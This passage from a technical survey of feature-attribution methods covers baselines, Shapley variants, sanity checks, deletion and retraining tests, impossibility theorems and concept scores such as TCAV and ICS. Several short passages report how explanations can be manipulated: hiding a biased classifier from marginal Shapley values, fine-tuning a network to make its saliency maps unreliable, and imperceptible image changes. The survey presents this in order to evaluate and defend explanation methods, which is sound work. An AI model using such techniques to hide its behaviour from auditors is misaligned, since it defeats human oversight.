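"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" concludes that attribution methods should satisfy input invariance: if the model cancels out a change to the inputs, the scores should stay the same. Integrated gradients satisfies this, even for checkered shifts, if the user adds the shift m to both the data and the baseline. The difference x − x′ then stays the same, and the path passes through the same internal states. The failures come from treating zero as absence regardless of what it encodes. In the shifted digits,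 zero is the brightest value, so a zero baseline is a white image.

Using a vector of zeros as the baseline without checking what zero represents is an easy error to make, and it doesn't reflect a difference in what people want to know. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before the photograph reaches the network, so a vector of zeros represents the average colour. The error is harder to correct in gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, because the zero baseline is built into their formulas.

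### Expected gradients

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with many real examples. Each step draws a training example x′ and a random fraction t between 0 and 1, and computes one gradient. The score is the average

ai = average of (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi, with the derivative taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

A black pixel can now get credit, because most training images have some other colour in that position. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, so they explain why this prediction is higher or lower than usual. If the data for the running example's function consist of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in equal numbers, the average output is 0.75, because three of the four baselines give an output of 1, and each feature scores only 0.125.

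Averaging over baselines converges more slowly than ordinary integrated gradients, because both the baseline and the position on the path vary. For language models answering test questions, *XU-RS* (2026) uses 512 samples from 256 reference prompts on one model and averages three sets of 1,024 samples each on another. Akhtar and Jalwana used only three baselines, with 50 steps for each, and found a gain of 3 to 8% over a black-image baseline. This was smaller than the gain they got from using the average pixel value as the baseline.

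When baselines are drawn from a distribution, the user still has to choose the distribution, and some choices are poor. In a linear model, the expected-gradients score is the weight times the feature's average difference from the baselines. If the baselines are the input plus Gaussian noise, that average is zero, so both investments in the earlier example would score 0, however much money was in them. Using training examples as baselines avoids this, but the method still evaluates the model on blends of two examples, such as a dog faded into a lorry, which the model never saw in training.

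### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Shapley methods can also fill in missing features with real data, in one of two ways. The marginal version draws the missing values from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from examples that match the input on the kept features. Both versions give the same scores when features are independent, but when features are correlated, one can give a feature a score of zero while the other does not.

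Suppose a lender's model is f(x1, x2) = x1, where x1 is 1 if the applicant repaid an earlier loan and x2 is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district. The model uses only x1. Each feature is 1 for half of the applicants, and the two are equal for 90% of them. We want to explain the output for an applicant with x1 = x2 = 1.

| Features kept | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
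|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repayment only | 1 | 1 |
| District only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. If all we know is that someone lives in the district, there is a 90% chance that they repaid, so the conditional average is 0.9. The marginal version ignores this connection. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives these Shapley values:

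| Version | Repayment | District |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both rows add up to 0.5, the output minus the average output. But the conditional version gives the district a score of 0.2, even though the model never uses the district.

Sturmfels and colleagues describe the wider dispute as whether an attribution should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". A regulator who wants to know whether the lender's program uses the district needs the marginal values, because the conditional value of 0.2 would wrongly suggest that it does. The conditional values help someone who wants to know how informative the district is about the model's decisions, perhaps because the repayment record is missing for some applicants. The two sides are mostly answering different questions, so more data or computation wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

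The marginal version has a weakness when the correlation is very strong. If the two features were always equal, a model that used only the district would make the same decision for every real applicant as one that used only repayment. The conditional values would be (0.25, 0.25) for both models. The marginal values would be (0.5, 0) for one and (0, 0.5) for the other, but only because their calculation includes outputs for applicants who don't exist. Slack and colleagues exploited this reliance on unrealistic inputs to hide a biased classifier.

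The conditional version can avoid such inputs if the conditional distribution is known, but the software usually has to estimate it. With 20 features, few or no other applicants may match the one being explained on ten of them, so the software has to fit a second model to the data. Mistakes in that model carry into the scores, and supporters of either version would count them as errors. KernelSHAP assumes by default that the features are independent, which avoids the estimate and in practice gives marginal values.

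### Baselines for language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black pixel, so researchers use several stand-ins for a missing token. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses all-zero embeddings as the baseline for integrated gradients. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the padding token, which normally fills up short inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the word with a mask token and asserts that this removes the word's meaning without creating unfamiliar inputs.

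Whether a model treats a baseline as missing information depends on how it was trained. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that ordinary language models learn to predict the next token from complete text. That training does not teach them to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. Their own model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model. During its training, a random share of the tokens is replaced with a mask token and the model learns to restore them, so it encounters the mask in many different contexts.

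They use the mask token's embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients and sum the scores over the entries of each token's embedding. When they later trained the model to follow instructions, they also masked tokens in the user's messages so that the baseline would stay familiar to the model there.

Using a mask that the model saw in training as the baseline deals with a real source of error, but the evidence that it improves attribution scores is more argument than measurement. The four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues track all concern the model's internal concepts, not its input tokens. Madsen and colleagues also describe the path from token to mask as running through states the model was trained on, but this is true only of its two ends, since training never shows the model a vector between them. Replacing tokens with the mask and measuring the change in the output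 would make fuller use of the training because it needs no intermediate points.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, use masks to isolate the effect of a prompt. Their baseline masks the whole prompt but keeps the words the model has generated so far, and the path runs between the activations at a chosen layer with and without the mask. The scores therefore add up to the change the prompt makes to the model's confidence in its answer. On logic puzzles the model solved, the positive scores fell on the facts needed for the answer much more than expected by chance. This is encouraging for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the mask itself helped.

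Some conclusions hold when the baseline changes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a removal test that replaced tokens first with zeros and then with padding. On LLaMA and Qwen models, the proposed methods ranked the same against the other methods in both versions. This makes the comparison more credible, but both baselines may be unfamiliar to the models in similar ways, and a stable ranking of methods doesn't mean that each word's score was stable.

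Even a learned baseline can represent the wrong kind of absence. *Beyond Attention* (2026) studies a transformer that takes the bacteria in a sample as input, with each token combining an embedding for the species and one for its abundance. Setting the whole token to zero would erase the species as well as the abundance. The paper instead proposes keeping the species embedding and replacing the abundance embedding with the one the model learned for zero abundance. This measures the effect of the bacterium being present. Using a mask token would measure the effect of knowing the bacterium's abundance, which could be quite different if the model had learned to predict that abundance from the other species.

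## Testing whether feature scores reflect the model

We can check any score by hand for the function in our running example, but not for an image classifier, because nobody knows the right score for each pixel. Researchers therefore test attribution methods indirectly. They damage the model and see whether the attribution map changes, remove high-scoring features and track the output, or build tasks where they know in advance what the model has to use.

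### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that, at a minimum, a heat map should change when random numbers replace the network's weights, because the weights store what the network has learned. A map that stays the same can't help anyone find a fault in the model.

They randomised the top layer first and then worked downward until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for the Inception v3 image classifier. Separately, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. They compared the maps using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of values in small patches.

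| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM × guided backpropagation) | Almost none |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline stays visible |

For the methods in the last row, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of the absolute scores stayed well above zero. Both methods multiply by the input, so for a handwritten digit on a background of zeros, the map shows a plausible digit whatever the network has learned.

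Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images, exceeding 95% training accuracy, but learned no real connection between images and labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially compared with those from networks trained on the true labels, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps, so looking right is poor evidence that a map reflects the model.

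### What else the randomisation test measures

A map can stay the same for reasons unrelated to the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only thing in its image. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, in which case the correct maps for the trained and random networks are similar.

They built tasks where a trained network should use a different part of the image than a random network does. In one task, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect this. In another, each image paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation maps differed between trained and random networks, and on the paired images they highlighted the relevant object. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what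 the network has learned. But the evidence consists mostly of example maps, and it doesn't explain why Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly identical "cat" and "dog" maps from an ordinary classifier.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first is that a method could ignore the model, output fresh random numbers each time, and still get an almost perfect result. This is because SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is about zero when the maps are random and unrelated. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may explain part of their success on the test.

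The second problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no change higher up can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. If the stronger group's input to a randomly weighted unit is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more, by Binder and colleagues' formula. In a residual network, even the logits stayed correlated with their old values after one layer was randomised.

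The randomisation test also gives different results from tests that change the image. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and, for each method, replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each photograph with blurred copies. The patches chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) mattered more to the output than those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Some of the researchers helped to develop LRP, which does poorly on the randomisation test, but their argument about noise is mathematical and does not depend on who made it. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

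*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs to the test. The first averages out noise by sampling, and the second replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is random. Neither repair would make passing the test sufficient evidence of faithfulness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made a small change that let gradient times input and LRP pass the tests. The change compares each pixel's scores across all the labels and sets some of them to zero. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions drawn from images don't carry over directly to text.

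### Insertion, deletion and muFidelity

*RISE* introduced two widely used tests along with its attribution method. The deletion test removes pixels in order of score, highest first, and tracks the probability of the class. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

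The two tests can disagree even on a tiny model. Suppose we give the function from the running example a third input that it ignores, set all three inputs to 1, and remove features by setting them to 0.

| Ranking, highest score first | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, unused | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| x1, unused, x2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| unused, x1, x2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

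Deletion penalises the second ranking because the output doesn't fall until both x1 and x2 are removed, but insertion doesn't, because x1 alone is enough to reach the maximum output. Both tests use only the order of the features, so scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0) do as well as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar conflict for photographs. Maps that sharply pick out a small area do better on deletion, while maps that spread the scores over secondary evidence do better on insertion. As the grid of image regions became finer, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090 but insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper treats deletion as the better measure because its first steps stay close to the real image.

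In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the choice of test almost reverses the ranking on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| ε-LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

These are averages over 100 images with a spread of about 0.2 for insertion, so the small differences among the last three methods mean little.

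*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that rankings of attribution methods under these tests also depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, identifies two more factors, the size of the removed regions and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one. A published claim that one method beats another on deletion is therefore hard to interpret without these details.

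A method can also gain an advantage by training for the test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a method that learns to rank image regions by importance. Its good deletion and insertion results could merely reflect its training objective, so the paper adds other removal tests and a comparison with object outlines to rule this out.

muFidelity uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It removes random subsets S of the features and computes a correlation over those subsets:

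muFidelity = correlation between Σ ai over the features i in S, and f(x) − f(x with S removed)

For the running function with its original two features, removing each of the four possible subsets lowers the output by 0, 0, 0 and 1. Scores of (0.5, 0.5) have a muFidelity of 0.82, and scores of (1, 0) have 0.58. No pair of scores can exceed 0.82, because the two features overlap and their effects aren't additive. A low muFidelity may therefore reflect interactions in the model rather than a bad method. The measure also ignores scale, so (5, 5) has the same muFidelity as (0.5, 0.5).

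For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a similar pair of tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. The paper also notes that some evaluations measure how closely the scores add up to the change in output, a test that complete methods pass by construction.

### Removing pixels and retraining

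When deletion lowers the output, the cause may be that the altered image looks nothing like the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to address this:

1. Score the pixels of every image in the dataset.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels with a constant value.
3. Train new networks on the altered images, five times for each setting.
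4. Measure their accuracy on altered test images.

The new networks were trained on images with missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information. If accuracy does not fall, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, or the remaining ones may contain the same information. The paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. ROAR also tests the original network only indirectly, since a retrained network can rely on a cue that the original never used.

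*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several popular methods did little better than a random ranking in the original experiments. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that networks kept their full accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, until 70% of the pixels were removed using the rankings from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a SHAP variant for deep networks). *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly despite its axioms, while Grad-CAM did well. That comparison took 120 training runs, covering eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats each.

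Grad-CAM's lead may come largely from its smoothness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that ROAR favours blurry maps. ROAD, a later test that fills in removed pixels more naturally so it needs no retraining, favours them too. This is probably because a network can guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a solid missing patch. The CIFAR-10 experiment supports this explanation. Its own method initially did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing the map was enough to bring the two to a similar level. Grad-CAM's good ROAR results therefore don't show that it identifies individual pixels more faithfully than integrated gradients does.

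### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling what the model can use. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) put four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and measured the share of positive scores that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. Spreading the scores evenly would give a share of 0.25. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence and computed 2,000 maps per method.

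In an ordinary network, the other three photographs can still influence the logit. For example, two breeds of dog share many features, so a faithful map may highlight both. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version, DiFull, that processes each photograph separately and gives each its own output layer, so any score outside the right photograph is definitely wrong. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

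| Method | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods at the input | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients at the last spatial layer | Very good | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM at the last spatial layer | Very good | Worse, because it highlights both copies of the class |
| Occlusion at the input | Worse than at later layers | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

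Gradient methods pass DiFull almost automatically, since a disconnected photograph has a gradient of zero. The ordinary grid is more informative. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network above the last spatial layer, while integrated gradients explains the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied both to the same layer, the difference between them largely disappeared, which weakens earlier comparisons that ranked Grad-CAM higher.

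Smoothing also helped. On the VGG11 network, smoothed integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The smoothing kernel was 257 pixels wide, wider than a single photograph in the grid, so this result shows that the map highlighted the right quarter of the image but is little evidence that the detail is right. None of the grid tests can check whether the scores within the right photograph are correct.

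A newer comparison also overturned a ranking based on the pointing game, which gives a method a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. LIME and KernelSHAP give every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for first place, and a common software package counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, the two methods lost most of their advantage. Averaging every map over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels also narrowed the gaps between the leading methods. LRP-γ (a variant of LRP) and AttnLRP then led on the ViT-B/16 transformer, while Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and LRP-γ led on ResNet-50.

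Planted cues also provide a known answer. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* trains networks to respond to a small trigger, so the scores should fall on the trigger. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses models whose behaviour is known, an approach modelled on unit tests in software engineering. According to the paper, most other metrics give only a rough idea of how methods compare, because nobody knows the correct scores. However, an artificial cue may be easier to find than the overlapping cues in an ordinary classifier.

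### A limit on complete and linear methods

Some failures don't depend on the choice of test. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how a small change in one feature from its current value would affect the output. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, or a doctor might ask whether a classifier responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

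Their theorem covers complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Four models with a single feature show the problem. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Score of x | Gradient at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
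|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| f(x) = min(1, 2x) | 1 | 0 | No change |
| f(x) = min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | −1 | Output falls |
| f(x) = 1 | 0 | 0 | No change |

The first three models get the same score but respond in three different ways. The second and fourth respond in the same way but get different scores. The gradient gives the right answer each time. If there are other features, we can add functions of them to any of these models, and linearity keeps the score of x the same.

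The theorem supposes that a user looks at a feature's score and decides between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the user's worst-case chance of recognising the second kind when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of not reporting it when the first kind is present. For any complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the score and tossed a coin would reach exactly 1.

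The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes models that combine the local behaviours in question with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

The theorem covers the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 examples per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the network actually responded. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result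 counts less against the methods because the features were single pixels, and changing one pixel usually has little effect on a classifier.

The theorem doesn't address a feature's contribution relative to a baseline. In the first three models, x did raise the output from 0 to 1, but reading its score as a prediction about small changes is a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival, which doesn't follow from those values. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, where every method identifies the response correctly. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) attributes the negative result to the generality of the theorem's assumptions, so guarantees may still be possible for narrower families of models.

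Users can also measure the model's response directly by changing the feature and running the model again. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are guaranteed to detect a relevant effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Disagreement and manipulated maps

Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction, which *XAI-Units* calls the "disagreement problem". Disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong, because they may measure different things, as occlusion and Shapley values do for the running function. The disagreement becomes a practical problem when a user picks whichever map looks most convincing.

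Retraining a model can also change its feature scores. If two features are almost interchangeable, one network may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking that doesn't allow ties must then either change between the networks or be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this argument as a theorem and gives a computer-checked proof. The change isn't a defect when the goal is to explain one particular network, but it matters more to a scientist who treats the ranking as a finding about the data.

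An adversary can alter a map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites two studies in which changes to the image that people can't see altered the maps. A tiny change can have this effect if it moves the input across a bend like the one in the running function, where the gradient suddenly drops to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLUs and maxima with smoother functions and got more reliable explanations on a removal-based measure, so sharp bends in the network are probably part of the problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* describes an attack in which an adversary fine-tunes the network itself to make its saliency maps unreliable.

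### Do heat maps help people?

A faithful map is of little use if people can't draw the right conclusion from it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this for LIME with a classifier they had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is a clear success, but snow is easy to see and the explanations isolated it almost perfectly. The students also saw the same predictions twice, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much the second look alone would have helped.

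Selvaraju and colleagues showed people maps that explained a model's prediction for one of two objects in a photograph, and asked which object it was. People answered correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps are class-specific. Recognising the explained class is easier than predicting what the model will do with a new image, which requires knowing what the model used within the highlighted region.

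## Scoring a concept that is given as a direction

A user who suspects that a model relies on a concept, such as stripes, can test this. They collect pictures of stripes, find a direction in activation space that represents stripes, and score that direction the way other methods score a pixel. As before, a = h(x) is the activation, and g is the upper part of the network that turns a into a logit.

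### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find the direction in three steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

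The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector v that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the concept pictures. The pictures can come from outside the model's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the model's classes. In some experiments, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

The classifier's accuracy on new pictures roughly measures how well the layer represents the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to detect at every layer, while objects and people became easier to detect in later layers. High accuracy only means that the activations contain information about the concept, and the rest of the network may not use that information.

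### The TCAV score

To test whether the network uses the concept, Kim and colleagues compute how fast the logit changes as the activation moves in the direction of the CAV:

S = ∇g(a) · v

Their method is called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If a small step toward "striped" would raise the "zebra" logit in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9.

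Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. To filter out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues typically train 500 for a concept, each with a different random set, and keep the concept only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer.

The concepts that passed mostly made sense, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Some were worrying, such as "female" for aprons. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, an aneurysm concept that doctors associate with more severe disease scored fairly high for the "mild" grade. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and its reliance on this concept is a plausible cause of that error.

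Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where the right answer was partly known. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, to find out how much it relied on the picture. The networks relied mostly on the picture for cabs, regardless of the captions, but for cucumbers they relied on it more when more captions were wrong. TCAV scores showed the same pattern for both classes.

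They then showed 50 people heat maps for two of these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People correctly identified which was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

### What the derivative leaves out

S is a saliency score for a direction. If the CAV pointed along a single entry of the activation, S would be the partial derivative with respect to that entry. S therefore measures sensitivity and has the same saturation problem as a saliency map.

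The earlier "zebra" example shows this. Its function is g(u1, u2) = min(1, u1 + u2), where u1 is the amount of "stripes" and u2 is the amount of "mane". Suppose the CAV for stripes is (1, 0).

| Stripes, mane | Logit | Derivative along stripes | Counted as positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | No |

The photograph with more stripes doesn't count toward the TCAV score. If every zebra photograph were like this one, "stripes" would score 0, the same as a concept that always lowers the logit. In a real network the derivative is rarely exactly zero, so where the logit is nearly flat, the derivative's sign may depend on small effects that have little to do with the prediction.

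TCAV also discards the size of the derivative. Suppose that in four zebra photographs the derivatives are 2, 2, 2 and −0.1 for stripes, and 0.01 in all four for dry grass. Grass gets a TCAV score of 1 and stripes get 0.75, although the network responds far more strongly to stripes.

The loss is worst at the penultimate layer, where the rest of the network is a linear map to the logits. The gradient is the same vector w for every image, so S is always w · v. The CAV's TCAV score can therefore only be 0 or 1, and if w · v is tiny, retraining the CAV on slightly different pictures may switch the score from one to the other.

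### A network that ignores colour

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, built a case where a concept is present in the activations but has almost no effect on the output. Each picture shows a red or green bar that is horizontal or vertical, with colour independent of orientation. They trained a three-layer network to detect the orientation, and it classified every test picture correctly. Changing a bar's colour changed the network's output by 0.0011 on average.

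A linear classifier could predict the colour perfectly from every layer. TCAV gave colour a significant score in two of the three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but their signs were consistent enough to pass the significance test.

The significance test can't detect this error because it tests whether the sign is consistent, not whether the effect is large. Training more CAVs makes this worse, since even a very small effect becomes significant with enough of them. TCAV can show that a network responds to a concept in a consistent direction, but not how much of the prediction is due to that concept.

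### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues replace the derivative at one point with the average derivative along a path, as integrated gradients does. The path runs straight from a baseline activation a′ to the actual activation a. Their score, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), is

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] · ∫ ∇g(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The factor in square brackets is the displacement, or how far the activation moves in the direction of the CAV. The integral is the average slope in that direction. ICS scores a single prediction, and averaging it over many images gives a score for a class.

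If the CAVs in the "zebra" example are (1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1) for mane, ICS is the same as integrated gradients. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an activation of (1, 1), each concept scores 0.5.

Reversing the CAV doesn't change ICS, because the displacement and the slope both change sign. "Striped" and "not striped" therefore get the same score if their CAVs are exact opposites. A positive score can mean either that the image has more of a concept that raises the output or that it has less of one that lowers it. The sign of the displacement shows which is the case.

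On the bars, ICS for colour was close to zero. ICS for orientation, measured as a change in the predicted probability of "vertical", was about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. We would expect these scores if the baseline leaves the network undecided.

A baseline that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral to the network. Schrouff and colleagues gave the orientation network several baselines with no bar and recorded its output.

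| Baseline | Predicted probability of "vertical" |
|---|---|
| Black image | 62% |
| White image | 100% |
| Average of the training images | 66% |
| Average activation | 1% to 6%, depending on the layer |
| Activation chosen to make the network undecided | 50% |

The network already gives "vertical" a probability near 1 on the white baseline image, so the output for a vertical bar is almost the same and there is almost no difference to explain. Checking the output at the baseline before computing any scores would reveal this problem.

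### Baselines made from the concept

Schrouff and colleagues also propose baselines that remove only the concept in question. The concept-forgetting baseline takes a step of length λ away from the concept:

a′ = a − λv

The concept-occluding baseline chooses the step so that the activation lands exactly on the boundary of the linear classifier that produced the CAV. If b is the classifier's constant term, then

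a′ = a − (a · v + b)v

The classifier can't tell at that point whether the concept is present.

The concept-forgetting baseline makes the integral unnecessary. Since a − a′ = λv and v has length 1, the displacement is λ. As t goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves at the constant rate λv, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate λ∇g · v. Integrating gives

ICS = λ · ∫ ∇g · v dt = g(a) − g(a′)

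ICS is then the drop in the output when we remove some of the concept. Computing it takes two runs of the upper part of the network and no gradients. The same proof works for the concept-occluding baseline, which is the special case λ = a · v + b.

This is effectively occlusion for concepts, and it has the same problem with redundant causes. In the "zebra" example at (1, 1), removing one unit of stripes gives (0, 1), where the logit is still 1. Stripes and mane therefore both score 0, whereas each scored 0.5 with the baseline (0, 0).

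The user also has to choose λ. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a small λ gives every concept a score near zero, while a large one can make every direction look relevant. Moving the activation along a CAV is also not the same as changing the concept in the picture, and the altered activation may not correspond to any possible image. In one experiment, Schrouff and colleagues reflected the activation across the classifier's boundary, which reversed the classifier's answer about the concept. They could find an input that produced this activation but looked identical to the original picture, and the network's prediction stayed the same.

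### Comparing ICS with TCAV

Schrouff and colleagues compared the two scores on photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The concept "dog" should matter only to the object network, and "bedroom" only to the scene network. Their measure, the contrast, is a concept's score for its own class in the relevant network minus its highest score for any class in the other network.

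An ideal TCAV contrast would be 0.5, because the score should be 1 in the relevant network and 0.5 in the other. At the last layer of a ResNet-50, the median contrasts for six concepts were all close to 0 or 1. For most concepts, the 95% interval covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. ICS gave positive contrasts at that layer with every baseline, but their size depended heavily on the baseline.

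| Concept | Concept-forgetting, λ = 100 | Black image | Undecided network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bowling alley | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Schrouff and colleagues treat a larger contrast as better, but the baseline with the largest contrast isn't necessarily the most accurate. A longer step away from the concept can change the output more, and a step of 100 may take the activation far outside its usual range. The evidence that ICS separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones is strong at this layer. At earlier layers, the contrasts with the other two baselines were close to zero.

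ICS also changed the conclusions about an ordinary image classifier. For "basketball", TCAV gave scores of 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender, which suggests a serious bias. The ICS scores for both were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained with shuffled labels, while "ball" and "hoop" scored clearly higher. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model is unbiased.

### Double counting

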